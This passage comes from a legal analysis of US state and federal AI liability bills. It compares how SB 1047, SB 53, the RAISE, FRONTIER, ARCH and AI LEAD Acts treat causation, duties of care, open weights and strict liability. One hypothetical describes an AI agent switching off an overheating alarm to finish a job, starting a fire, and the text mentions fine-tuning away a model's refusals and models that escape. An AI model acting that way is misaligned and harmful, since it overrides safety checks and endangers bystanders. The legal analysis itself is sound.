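The second condition is the hardest to meet. If "probable" means more likely than not, a mass poisoning is almost never a probable consequence of releasing a model, even if it is foreseeable that one of the model's millions of users will attempt one. Courts sometimes use "probable" more loosely, but developers would have insisted on the literal meaning. The test was also part of the definition of critical harm, and the bill prohibited deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so the test affected what developers had to do before a disaster. On the literal reading, a developer could have ignored most weapons misuse, even though weapons came first on the bill's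 list of dangers.

The New York State Senate's amended text of the RAISE Act drops all three conditions. Like the original, it lets a large developer argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible, but it sets no rule for whether a court should accept that argument.

### Blaming the model

A developer might also argue that the model was the intervening actor. California has barred that defence since January 1, 2026. *Civil Code section 1714.46* (Public.Law) prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused" the harm. The defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, so a developer could argue that nobody could have foreseen what the system did.

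Tsalidis's draft ARCH Act goes further by also barring the defence that a model acted "unexpectedly or contrary to its design", which would otherwise be an obvious response to an accident involving a new capability.

Kim (2023) gives a reason for such rules in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency*. Kim argues that AI systems do harm through the ways people use them, and that the main difficulty for tort law is the number of people whose actions come between the system and the injury. A defence based on the model's autonomy would let all of those people avoid explaining their decisions.

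### Public information and other software

SB 1047 excluded harm caused by information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. This exclusion resembles the but-for test, because the model was probably unnecessary if a public library has a book containing the same instructions. SB 53's exclusion covers information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form". A recipe scattered across 40 chemistry papers might satisfy SB 1047's exclusion but not SB 53's, because it is not in a similar form to a single set of instructions adapted to the attacker's equipment.

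SB 53 excludes public information only if it is available from a source other than a foundation model, so a developer can't rely on the exclusion by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. SB 1047 ruled out only covered models and their derivatives as sources, which would have let developers point to a smaller model. Neither the original RAISE Act nor the ARCH Act excludes public information.

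SB 53 also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Suppose a water company uses a model to write reports while a separate program controls the pumps, and the pump program fails. The model was part of the system but contributed nothing to the harm. SB 53's definition already requires a material contribution, even without this exclusion.

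SB 1047's exclusion, by contrast, covered cases where the model had not materially contributed to the other software's *ability* to cause harm. An agent that launches ransomware that criminals finished writing years ago adds nothing to what the ransomware can do, so its developer could have relied on that exclusion. Under SB 53, the agent's decision to launch the ransomware is a contribution to the harm.

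### An attack that comes nine months sooner

Suppose a group that includes a trained chemist makes a nerve agent and kills 120 people at a railway station. Every fact the group used appears in published papers. Without a model, the group would have needed 14 months of reading and failed attempts. The group used a model to find out which papers to trust and why each batch had failed, and finished in five months.

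The families can argue that a later attack would have killed different people, so the particular death each of them is suing over would not have happened without the model. The developer will respond that the model only changed the date of the attack. Courts have accepted similar arguments, such as that speeding may put a car under a tree just as it falls but does not make the tree more likely to fall.

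However, saving time makes an attack more likely to succeed, because every extra month gives the police another chance to find the group and its members another chance to quit. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each month that one of these things ends the plot. The chance of lasting another nine months is 0.9^9, or about 39 percent, so there is a 61 percent chance that the plot would have failed without the model. That satisfies the more-likely-than-not standard. If the monthly chance is 5 percent, the chance that the plot would have failed drops to 37 percent, which does not satisfy the standard. If *h* is the monthly chance of failure and *s* is the number of months saved, the probability that the plot would have failed without the model is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*s*. The families therefore need evidence about the plot as well as the model, although no court will have a reliable value for *h*.

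The wording of the statute can change the result. SB 53 probably covers the risk of such an attack, since a group would hire an expert to diagnose failed batches, and no published paper contains that advice in a similar form. It is less certain that SB 1047 applies, because the developer could argue that the chemist was already capable and that an ordinary person could have found every fact. The families' best answer would be that they object to the troubleshooting, which is more a service than information.

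The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act covers only weapons assistance "that is not publicly available". A developer might argue that anything its chatbot tells every subscriber is publicly available. A court would probably reject that reading because it would exempt the most widely used models. The drafters could prevent the argument by adding "from a source other than a foundation model", which the bill already uses in its exclusion.

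| Text | Required link | Special test for harm by another person | Public-information exclusion | Nine months saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Caused or materially enabled | None | An ordinary person could reasonably find it | Uncertain |
| Original RAISE Act | Caused or materially enabled | Three conditions | None | No, if "probable" is literal |
| SB 53, SB 315, amended RAISE Act | Materially contribute | None | Available in a substantially similar form | Probably |
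| FRONTIER Act | Materially contribute | None | Same, and the assistance itself must not be public | Probably |
| ARCH Act | Caused | None | None | Depends on proof of causation |

### Evidence of what the model contributed

The most direct evidence is the log of the attackers' conversations with the model. It shows what they asked, what they already knew and whether they followed the advice. The developer usually holds the log if the attackers used its app, and the deployer may have one if they used another company's product. Either may have deleted it. If the attackers ran a downloaded model on their own computer, the only log may be on a machine the police have seized.

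An uplift study measures how much a model improves people's performance at a task by comparing participants who are given the model with participants who aren't. Suppose 10 percent succeed without the model and 25 percent with it. If the model never causes anyone to fail who would otherwise have succeeded, 15 of every 25 successes with the model, or 60 percent, depended on it. That share exceeds 50 percent only when the model more than doubles the success rate. The study describes an average participant, so a trained chemist's lawyers and a novice's victims would both dispute how well it fits their case.

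Developers hold many of these results. On a New York State Senate page, the RAISE Act's sponsors quote OpenAI's finding that its latest model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat and was "on the cusp" of helping novices. Such a statement is evidence of foreseeability as well as capability.

Expert witnesses can connect the general evidence to the particular attack. A chemist could read the log and estimate how long each problem would have taken without help, and an engineer could ask the same version of the model the same questions. The engineer's test is possible only if the developer has kept that version, and victims may have trouble getting access to it.

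SB 1047 would have helped here by requiring developers to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, for as long as the model was available and five years after. It also required developers to take reasonable care to ensure that people could reliably trace a model's actions, and any resulting critical harm, back to the model. The original RAISE Act had a similar rule on test records but no tracing duty. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, which are much less useful for reconstructing a particular attack.

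Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, warns that liability can discourage developers from investigating risks, since a company that never runs an uplift study has no damaging result to hand over. This is a good argument for requiring such studies, whatever the liability rule.

### Dividing liability among several companies

Suppose one company trains a general model. A startup fine-tunes it (trains it further on extra data) and removes its refusals. A software firm then sells access to the altered model without checking who its customers are, and one customer uses it in an attack that causes $2 billion of damage.

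In an ordinary tort case, a jury might assign 30 percent of the responsibility to the original developer, 50 percent to the startup and 20 percent to the software firm. If the startup's share is $1 billion and it has only $10 million, it can't pay the other $990 million. Under joint and several liability, victims can collect the full damages from any of the companies, and a company that pays more than its share can seek contribution from the others. If each company owes only its own share, the victims bear the loss. States differ on which rule they use.

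The ARCH Act imposes joint and several liability on the "chain of development", meaning the frontier developers that trained, modified or released the model or its predecessors. A court would divide the cost among them according to what each contributed to the harmful capability, how much each shaped how the model was deployed, and how close each was to the harm. The chain excludes anyone too remote to be a proximate cause.

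A company counts as a frontier developer only if it conducted or directed a training run above 10^26 operations, or if it controls, is controlled by or is under common control with a company that did. The draft exempts independent deployers and integrators. If the startup and the software firm in the example are independent and have never trained a model on that scale, they would owe nothing under the act, and the original developer would be strictly liable for the full $2 billion. The victims could still sue the other two for negligence. But the startup made the model dangerous by removing its refusals, and a strict liability rule that applies only to the original developer gives startups less reason to be careful. The ARCH Act also voids contracts that would make smaller companies reimburse the developer. SB 1047 had a similar rule against contracts that shifted liability to customers.

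The AI LEAD Act's definition of "substantial modification" could help separate a developer's responsibility from a deployer's. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's text, a deployer makes such a modification when it deliberately changes a product's purpose, function or use in a way that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. Removing a model's refusals might not qualify, because developers know that people do it.

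Under SB 1047, a company that spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model created a new covered model and became its developer. If the fine-tuning used less computation than that, the result was a "covered model derivative", and the original developer had to take reasonable care to prevent it from causing critical harm. Unmodified copies and copies combined with other software were also derivatives.

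The definition of a derivative seems to contain a drafting mistake. It covered a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so it excluded a copy fine-tuned for $5,000 to remove the model's refusals. The state could still have argued that releasing the original model had materially enabled the harm.

The original RAISE Act also covered distilled models, which developers train on a larger model's outputs, if the computing cost more than $5 million. The amended act drops this rule and counts only the computing power used in training, so a distilled model below 10^26 operations is not a frontier model, even if developers trained it on a frontier model's outputs.

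### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. Anyone can then run the model privately or fine-tune it. The developer cannot monitor how downloaded copies are used, correct a dangerous flaw in them or take them back. The FRONTIER Act lists releasing weights as an example of a substantial modification, a change in deployment that calls for a new risk assessment.

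Under the ARCH Act, a developer that releases weights is strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any copy or derived model, if the harm occurs within five years of the release. Neither the foreseeability requirement nor the time limit applies to closed models. If a developer released weights in June 2027, this provision would not cover an attack in July 2032, even if the model gave the same help as in an attack within the five years. Victims could try to rely on the act's general rule, which has no time limit, but courts usually prefer the more specific provision. The foreseeability requirement is also hard to reconcile with the ban on arguing that a model acted unexpectedly. A developer could presumably still argue that nobody would have predicted such a harm.

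*The Wrong Fix*, an attack on the RAISE Act by the advocacy group Alliance for the Future, argues that the bill would make upstream developers liable for harm they did not cause and could not control, even after others had modified their models. A closed developer can ban suspicious customers and raise prices to cover insurance. A company that gives away its model weights can do neither, so it might stop releasing them, leaving researchers and small firms dependent on a few companies' paid services.

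The group also claims that a developer would have had to prove it was not responsible, but the bill that passed did not put that burden on developers. The attorney general had to bring the case, and harm inflicted by another person counted only if all three conditions were met.

The better reply to the objection is that the developer chose to give up control. It knows before release that some users will remove the model's refusals, and it can remove those refusals itself and test what the model then does. Care matters most before release because no later correction will reach every copy.

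That reply is a better argument for a negligence rule than for the ARCH Act. A developer that tested a version without refusals and found no meaningful help with weapons would have a good defence to a negligence claim, but would still have to pay for foreseeable harm under the ARCH Act. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence takes better account of the benefits risky activities bring to others. Those benefits are unusually large for open-weight models, because the developer gives most of them away.

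## Duties of care and duties to disclose

A negligence rule requires someone to decide how much care is enough, and California's SB 1047 would have left that decision to a court. Later laws in California, New York and Illinois instead require a developer to publish its own safety plan and follow it. Both designs depend on fault, so a developer that does everything the statute requires is not liable under it, however much harm its model causes.

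### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

Until August 2024, SB 1047 required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The phrase comes from accounting, where it means an auditor has a high degree of confidence, short of certainty, that a company's books contain no serious errors. Critics objected that no developer could honestly claim such confidence while methods for testing models were so new. The Assembly Appropriations Committee replaced the phrase with "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence.

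The amendment made less difference than it appears to, because the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), also barred a developer from releasing a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable critical harm. Suppose a company runs every known test for help with biological weapons, and its scientists still cannot tell whether the model is dangerous. The company cannot give assurance, but it may have taken as much care as anyone could, so the amendment alone seems to let it release the model. Under the bar on unreasonable risk, however, the company would have had to hold the model back if the scientists' remaining doubts were serious enough.

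The duty started before training, when the developer had to write a safety and security protocol and secure the model against theft and misuse. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. A court deciding whether the developer had been careful enough would have considered:

1. the quality of the developer's protocol;
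2. how faithfully the developer followed it;
3. whether the protocol, as written and as carried out, was worse than, similar to or better than those of developers of comparably powerful models;
4. how rigorously the developer investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risk of critical harm.

The bill made these factors "relevant but not conclusive", so a developer with the best protocol in the industry could still lose a lawsuit if it ignored an obvious danger.

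SB 1047 would have imposed a duty of reasonable care on developers by statute, instead of leaving victims to prove that duty. It would also have let the attorney general seek an order against a careless release before anyone was hurt. An unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes the bill as only clarifying a duty that developers already had under tort law, but these provisions would have gone further.

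### The $500 million misreading

Under SB 1047, the attorney general could sue a developer only for violating the bill's requirements, and causing harm was not in itself a violation. Critics often claimed, incorrectly, that the bill would make a developer liable whenever its model caused $500 million of harm. Suppose a developer tests its model thoroughly and installs strong safeguards, but hackers use a trick nobody had anticipated to make the model black out a city, causing $600 million of damage. If the developer has met the bill's other requirements, it owes no penalty or damages under the bill.

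The claim was also wrong about smaller harms. The California Legislature allowed penalties for a violation that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety, and it set no minimum amount of harm. If a developer had neglected its safeguards against attacks on infrastructure and a minor attack had killed one hospital patient, the state could have sought a penalty. It could have sought an injunction even if the violation had harmed nobody.

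The $500 million figure helped describe the disasters that developers had to guard against. A careless developer could therefore owe money for a smaller accident, but probably only if it arose from the same danger. Courts generally limit negligence liability to the risks that made the conduct careless. For example, skimping on tests for biological weapons would not have made a developer liable for a delivery van crash caused by its model.

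The critics' argument about hindsight was stronger. The ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk had no exception for a developer that tested carefully and missed the danger. Courts normally judge a risk by what a reasonable person could have known at the time, but jurors who have just heard of a $600 million blackout may struggle to believe the risk ever looked small. In practice, this could have brought the bill closer to the rule its critics described. Every negligence defendant faces this problem, though, and it tends to be worst after the largest accidents.

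### Publishing a plan and following it

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) mentions care only in its opening findings, which declare that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care". The rest of the law imposes no duty to do so. The findings in the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, contain the same statement. Findings can help a court interpret a statute, but they don't create duties by themselves.

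The binding duties in SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 mostly concern documents. A large frontier developer (one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates) must publish a framework covering ten subjects. These include the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, the precautions the developer will apply, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer must also follow its framework, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It faces a penalty only for breaking one of these duties.

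Suppose a developer's framework sets a limit on a model's skill at cyberattacks. The developer tests a new model, finds that it scores below the limit, and releases it with the promised monitoring. Two months later, an agent running on the model shuts down a hospital network without human direction, and 60 patients die. If the developer reports the incident on time, it has kept its promises and told the truth, so it owes no penalty under any of the three laws, even if a better test would have revealed the danger.

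The laws set a minimum for what a framework contains. California's SB 53 defines a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks, so a framework probably has to include some precautions, though weak ones would probably be enough. New York's law requires slightly more, because a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California's requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. Illinois's law uses California's wording but adds a yearly independent audit from 2028. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework and disclosure rules, but does not have to judge whether its models are safe.

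A developer can also weaken its framework. In all three states, it has 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it. A developer could raise its limit on models' cyberattack capability, release a model the next day, and publish the change and its reasons three weeks later. The attorney general could argue that the developer had to comply with the published version until it published a new one, but the laws do not settle this.

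These laws are stricter than negligence in one respect. They excuse a false statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, but they have no such excuse for departing from the framework. If an engineer forgets a promised test, the company is in breach even if everyone was trying to comply, although the penalty depends on how severe the violation was.

| What the developer did | SB 1047 | SB 53, amended RAISE Act, SB 315 |
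|---|---|---|
| Took every reasonable precaution, but a disaster happened | No breach | No breach |
| Followed a weak plan exactly, and a disaster happened | Probably a breach | No breach |
| Skipped a promised test, with no harm or imminent threat | Breach, but no penalty; the state could seek an injunction | Breach, with a penalty |
| Skipped a promised test that would have prevented a disaster | Breach, with a penalty and damages | Breach, with a penalty |

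The main difference between the designs is in the second row. The table assumes a large developer that met its other duties. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must also publish a basic report on each new model, report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the three laws' main penalty clauses apply only to large developers.

### Benefits against risks in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would add a judgement about whether a developer's precautions are good enough. Under the text that Representative Lori Trahan's office published, precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. A June discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), had essentially the same test.

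Private assessors licensed by the Commerce Department would apply the test. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) calls it the benchmark for their assessments, which would cover only "very large" developers. To qualify, a developer must have had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains that the assessor judges whether a framework would be adequate if followed, while a separate auditor checks whether the company followed it.

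One way to apply the test is to multiply each possible benefit and each possible catastrophe by its probability, then total the benefits (*B*) and the harms (*R*) separately. The precautions are acceptable when *B* > *R*. Suppose a model is expected to produce $40 billion in benefits and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. Then *R* is $10 billion, and the model passes easily.

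Now suppose a $50 million filter would halve the chance of the disaster. It would reduce the expected harm by $5 billion, a hundred times its cost. A developer that left it out would probably be negligent under the approach Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), which compares the burden of a precaution with the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. The FRONTIER Act weighs the whole model instead of the next precaution, so this model would pass without the filter. Assessors are required to recommend only the corrections needed to reach the acceptable level. The developer of a more useful model could therefore omit more low-cost precautions.

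The test could also be stricter than negligence. A model that offers little benefit and carries a risk nobody knows how to reduce would fail, even if its developer had taken every available precaution. The definition leaves open whether assessors should count all of a model's benefits or only those it adds to what existing models provide. If a safer rival already provides most of the benefits, counting only the additional ones would make the test much harder to pass.

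A developer could be penalised for refusing to hire an assessor, denying it access, ignoring its report or misrepresenting the response, but not merely for failing the test. If the assessor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend the model. If a model failed the test without posing an imminent risk, the developer would have to publish the unfavourable report, with redactions, but the bill would not force it to withdraw the model.

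The bill also directs the Commerce Department to set minimum requirements for frameworks, which the state laws leave mostly to developers. The Office of Rep. Trahan says developers' frameworks must meet these requirements, but the section requiring developers to write a framework does not mention them. A developer accused of falling short would probably point that out.

### Duties of care in the Senate drafts

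Senator Marsha Blackburn released a nearly 300-page discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, in March 2026. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), the draft's first title would impose a duty of care for chatbots and treat a breach as an unfair or deceptive practice under the Federal Trade Commission Act. Other provisions would make developers liable for negligence, and in some cases without fault, for harms including psychological anguish and damaged reputations, so the draft covers much more than critical harm. Blackburn had not formally introduced it when the firm wrote about it on March 20.

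The draft that senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating in September 2026 is closer to SB 1047. It would require companies to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays reporting by Reuters. The government could block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The senators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

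If that duty is worded to cover only the company's goal, a company that sincerely designs for safety but does it badly might still meet it. A duty of reasonable care would also cover poor execution. The power to block releases would have officials, rather than juries, judge the developer's precautions before release. Officials would avoid the hindsight that affects juries, but they would have less evidence.

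### Judging care in a young industry

In most negligence cases, a court can compare the defendant with others in the same trade. A surgeon's lawyers, for example, call other surgeons to testify about how they perform the operation. This comparison is harder for frontier models because only a handful of companies train them, and their methods change with each generation. SB 1047's comparison with "comparably powerful models" would have been especially difficult for the leading company, whose newest model might have no equal for several months.

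The three state laws will make some practices more uniform. Davis Wright Tremaine calls them "a de facto national compliance standard", because developers of advanced models will operate in those states as well as nationally. The California Legislature found that the major developers had already made publishing a framework an industry best practice. A developer without one would therefore struggle to argue that it was careful. But a court would still need to determine how good a framework should be, not just whether a company has one.

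Even a settled industry custom does not decide whether a company was careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost the barges they were towing in a storm that a radio weather report would have warned them about. Few tug owners supplied radios, but Hand, the judge in the later barge case, still held the owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful precaution. If every frontier developer skipped the same inexpensive test, a court could find all of them careless.

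Without a reliable custom, a court could try to compare costs and benefits directly, but the probabilities are very uncertain. A $20 million testing programme that might prevent a $5 billion disaster is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the disaster by more than 0.4 percentage points. One expert might estimate the reduction at 0.01 points, which makes the programme worth $500,000, and another at one point, which makes it worth $50 million. A jury would have little basis for choosing between the two estimates.

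The developer's own records would often be more useful than evidence of what other companies did. If they showed that its engineers had found a cheap filter that stopped nearly every dangerous request, and that an executive had rejected it to avoid delaying a launch, a jury wouldn't need to compare the developer with other companies. SB 1047 would also have required developers to consider guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and other reputable bodies, which would have given courts a standard from outside the industry.

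### A published framework as evidence against its author

Most American courts let jurors see a company's internal safety rules but don't treat breaking one as negligence in itself. For example, a hospital that tells nurses to check patients every hour may be requiring more than the law does, and a nurse who checks after 70 minutes may still have been careful. A developer's framework is likely to carry more weight than a hospital handbook, because the law requires the developer to follow it. The framework also shows what the developer foresaw. If it names a test score at which a model could help build a weapon, the developer can hardly claim later that it didn't foresee that danger.

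Following its framework would help a developer defend itself, but it would not rule out liability. All three state laws preserve duties under other law, so a court could find a developer negligent for promising too little, even if it kept every promise.

The objection is that holding companies to their own promises discourages ambitious ones. A company that takes 11 of the 12 precautions it promised has broken the law, while a less safe rival that promised only three and took them all has complied. A cautious lawyer would advise the first company to promise less and to add phrases such as "where appropriate". *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers consider a trial audit before Illinois requires a real one, but the same lawyer might fear leaving a record of faults that the company knew about and did not fix.

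A weak framework is risky too. In a negligence case, the victims' lawyers would compare it with rival companies' stronger frameworks and ask why this developer had settled for less. SB 1047 made that comparison one of its four factors. It also required each protocol to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it, which would have made phrases like "where appropriate" harder to use. A company that finds a promise unworkable can amend the framework and publish its reasons instead of breaking the promise.

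These replies are convincing for SB 1047 and for ordinary negligence claims, where a court can consider whether the plan was good enough. They are weaker for the state disclosure laws, because an attorney general can penalise a developer for breaking a strong promise but usually not for making a weak one. Minimum requirements like those in the FRONTIER Act would reduce the problem if they bound developers, since a company could no longer avoid a breach by promising almost nothing.

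## Liability without proof of fault

Fault-based rules leave victims with the loss when a careful developer's model kills people. A plaintiff can seek strict liability instead by arguing that frontier AI development is an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting, or that the model is a defective product.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

Judges, rather than juries, decide which activities are abnormally dangerous. Most start from the Restatement of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of case law. The second edition lists six factors:

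1. a high degree of risk of some harm to people, land or belongings;
2. a likelihood that the harm will be great;
3. an inability to eliminate the risk through reasonable care;
4. the extent to which the activity is uncommon;
5. how unsuitable the activity is for the place where it happens;
6. the extent to which its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

Under the third edition's shorter test, the activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage.

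A frontier model could cause great harm, but it is less clear whether the risk is high, because nearly every use of a model is harmless and nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance of a catastrophe. However, the second Restatement's commentary accepts a fairly slight probability if the possible harm is bad enough, as with a nuclear explosion.

The third factor fits models best, since nobody can guarantee that a model will refuse every dangerous request. But it may not fit a disaster that ordinary care would have prevented. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a tank car leaked a toxic chemical near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to hold the shipper strictly liable because care could have prevented the leak, so negligence law could deal with it. A developer could likewise argue that negligence law is enough if a cheap filter would have stopped an attack.

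Whether training frontier models counts as common usage is also disputable. Only a handful of companies do it, but the Restatement's commentary treats power lines as common even though few companies run them. The location of a data centre hardly matters when its model can do harm anywhere. The value of AI to the community counts against strict liability under the second Restatement, but the third drops that factor.

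Strict liability may apply differently to training a model and releasing it. Courts have mostly refused to treat selling handguns as abnormally dangerous, because the danger comes from what buyers do with the guns. A developer would rely on those cases if a customer used its model to plan a poisoning. A stolen model is more like stolen explosives. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves blew up an explosives store in Alaska to hide their theft, and the state's supreme court held the companies that kept the explosives strictly liable for the damage nearby. Under these precedents, victims would have a better chance of winning if the model had been stolen or had escaped than if a customer had misused it.

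Congress could avoid the factors by making liability depend on the kind of harm. In a written statement for the US Senate, Mackenzie Arnold recommended strict liability for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Arnold compared this to the strict liability Congress already imposes for releasing hazardous chemicals.

### The ARCH Act's declaration

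Tsalidis's draft ARCH Act would take the decision away from judges by declaring that developing, training and releasing a frontier model is abnormally dangerous "within the meaning of the common law". The draft bases this on findings that the risk is severe, that reasonable care can't eliminate it, and that the activity is concentrated in a few companies that profit from it. The last finding isn't one of the Restatement's factors but resembles the one about common usage.

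Following industry practice would be no defence under the act.

The declaration may reach further than the drafter intended, because it has no minimum amount of harm and another section preserves all common-law claims. If an AI agent damaged a bakery's equipment and the repairs cost $50,000, the owner could not sue under the act. But the owner could argue that the ordinary common-law rule applies because the legislature has classified the developer's activity as abnormally dangerous. The developer would respond that this reading makes the act's thresholds pointless, and could add that the common-law rule covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous. The drafter could settle the matter by limiting the declaration to claims under the act.

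### Comparing the model with a person

Rhode Island's S 358, by state senator Victoria Gu, would have made developers strictly liable for accidental injuries to people who were not using the model. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025) presents S 358 and a House bill by Representative Lauren Carson as the same legislation.

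The House version, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025), applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and to some models fine-tuned from them. It has no minimum number of victims. The injured person must show that the model did something that would count as negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if an adult human did it. The claim fails if the user or any company that modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it.

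Suppose a farm uses an AI agent to run its grain dryers. The agent switches off an overheating alarm to finish on time, and a fire spreads to a neighbour's house. A human operator who did that would be negligent, so the developer would owe the neighbour compensation even if it had tested the model carefully. But if the fire started because of a fault that no competent operator would have noticed, the developer would owe nothing. Similarly, an employer pays for injuries that its employees carelessly cause at work, even if it hired and trained them well.

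Under the bill, the court also presumes that a model had whatever state of mind a person who acted the same way would have had, unless the developer proves otherwise. TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, objects that models "do not possess intent, knowledge, or purpose" (TechNet (2026), on a later version with the same rule). But the presumption does not require a theory of machine minds, because it compares only outward behaviour.

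S 358 would do little about deliberate attacks, because it does not hold a developer strictly liable for harm the user intends, such as when a user asks a model for help making a nerve agent. The bill is better suited to runaway AI agents and serious accidents.

A committee held S 358 for further study in March 2025, and BillTrack50's *RI S0358* lists it as dead as of June 20. BillTrack50 also lists a similarly designed New York bill, which went to a committee in January 2026.

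Carson tried again with the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026), which covers users as well as bystanders and has no computing threshold. It also gives developers a much stronger defence. A developer has an "absolute defense", even to claims under existing law, if the model met the standard of care for a human doing the same job. Suppose a model misses a tumour that most radiologists would also have missed, and its developer knew about the flaw but ignored a cheap fix. The patient might have a negligence claim today, but the bill would bar it. A committee again held the bill for further study on March 26, 2026, the last action listed in BillTrack50's *RI H8052*.

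### What makes a model defective

Product liability law recognises three types of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a loose wire in one toaster. A design defect affects every toaster of that type. The third type is a lack of adequate instructions or warnings.

All copies of a model have the same weights, so most AI cases will concern design or warnings. In design cases, some courts ask whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Others weigh its risks against its usefulness, and many of these require proof of a reasonable alternative design. This is a change the maker could have made that would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and without which the product was not reasonably safe.

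Suppose a model helps a group make a nerve agent, and the victims propose a filter on chemistry answers as the alternative design. The victims have a strong case if the filter would have blocked 95 percent of requests for weapons help and wrongly refused one ordinary chemistry question in 500. Their case is much weaker if it would have blocked 40 percent of those requests and wrongly refused one ordinary question in ten.

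The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports an argument that this test may not suit language models, because nobody can trace a particular answer to a piece of programming. But victims don't have to explain how the model produced the answer. An expert with access to the model can run it with and without the filter and compare the results.

The more serious limitation is that the test resembles negligence. Under both, liability depends on whether the maker left out a precaution worth taking. If nobody knows how to make a model safer without destroying its usefulness, the victims cannot offer an alternative design and may lose. The ARCH Act is meant to cover that remaining risk.

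### Two product liability bills

The AI LEAD Act would make AI systems products under federal law. Under the US Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), a developer is liable if the claimant proves any one of four grounds and shows that it was a proximate cause of the harm:

1. The developer failed to take reasonable care in designing the system.
2. The developer failed to take reasonable care in providing instructions or warnings.
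3. The system did not conform to an express warranty.
4. The system was in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" when someone used or misused it in a foreseeable way.

The design and warning claims require proof of carelessness, but the other two do not. A developer can be liable for a defective condition even if it took "all possible care".

A claimant alleging defective design must also prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The bill doesn't define that phrase, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. The bill states this requirement only for the negligent design claim. Claimants could therefore present the same complaint as a "defective condition" claim and argue that they don't have to prove an alternative design. A developer would reply that Congress can't have meant the requirement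 to be so easy to avoid. A court would have to decide between these readings because the bill doesn't define "defective condition".

The warranty claim could matter more than it seems to, because a warranty includes any "material, positive statement" about the system, and the bill does not require the victim to have read it. State law requires developers to disclose safety frameworks and model reports. If a developer promises in one of these documents that a filter will block weapons requests, and the filter isn't there, people injured in an attack might be able to sue for breach of warranty.

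The bill also lets courts infer a defect from the kind of accident that defects ordinarily cause. The inference would help victims most in cases such as an AI agent suddenly shutting down a pump, and least in attacks planned by a criminal. A system that violates an applicable safety statute also counts as defective with respect to the risks the statute addresses. Victims might cite California's SB 53, although a developer could respond that the law regulates companies' conduct, not the design of models.

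The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary emphasises that the bill doesn't prescribe the steps a company must take. Drug & Device Law (2025), a blog for lawyers who defend manufacturers, objects that the bill's findings treat pending accusations against chatbots as established. It also notes that the bill has no separate claim for manufacturing defects. Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act uses the same four grounds for liability, according to Fox Rothschild's *Trump America AI Act Bill Sets Direction for Future US AI Regulation* (2026). An Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act*, uses the first three.

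The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for states, keeps each state's existing product liability law and classifies frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. Like the AI LEAD Act, it does not require a catastrophe, so one injured person could sue. However, it covers only frontier models, and the claims it allows include those for manufacturing defects.

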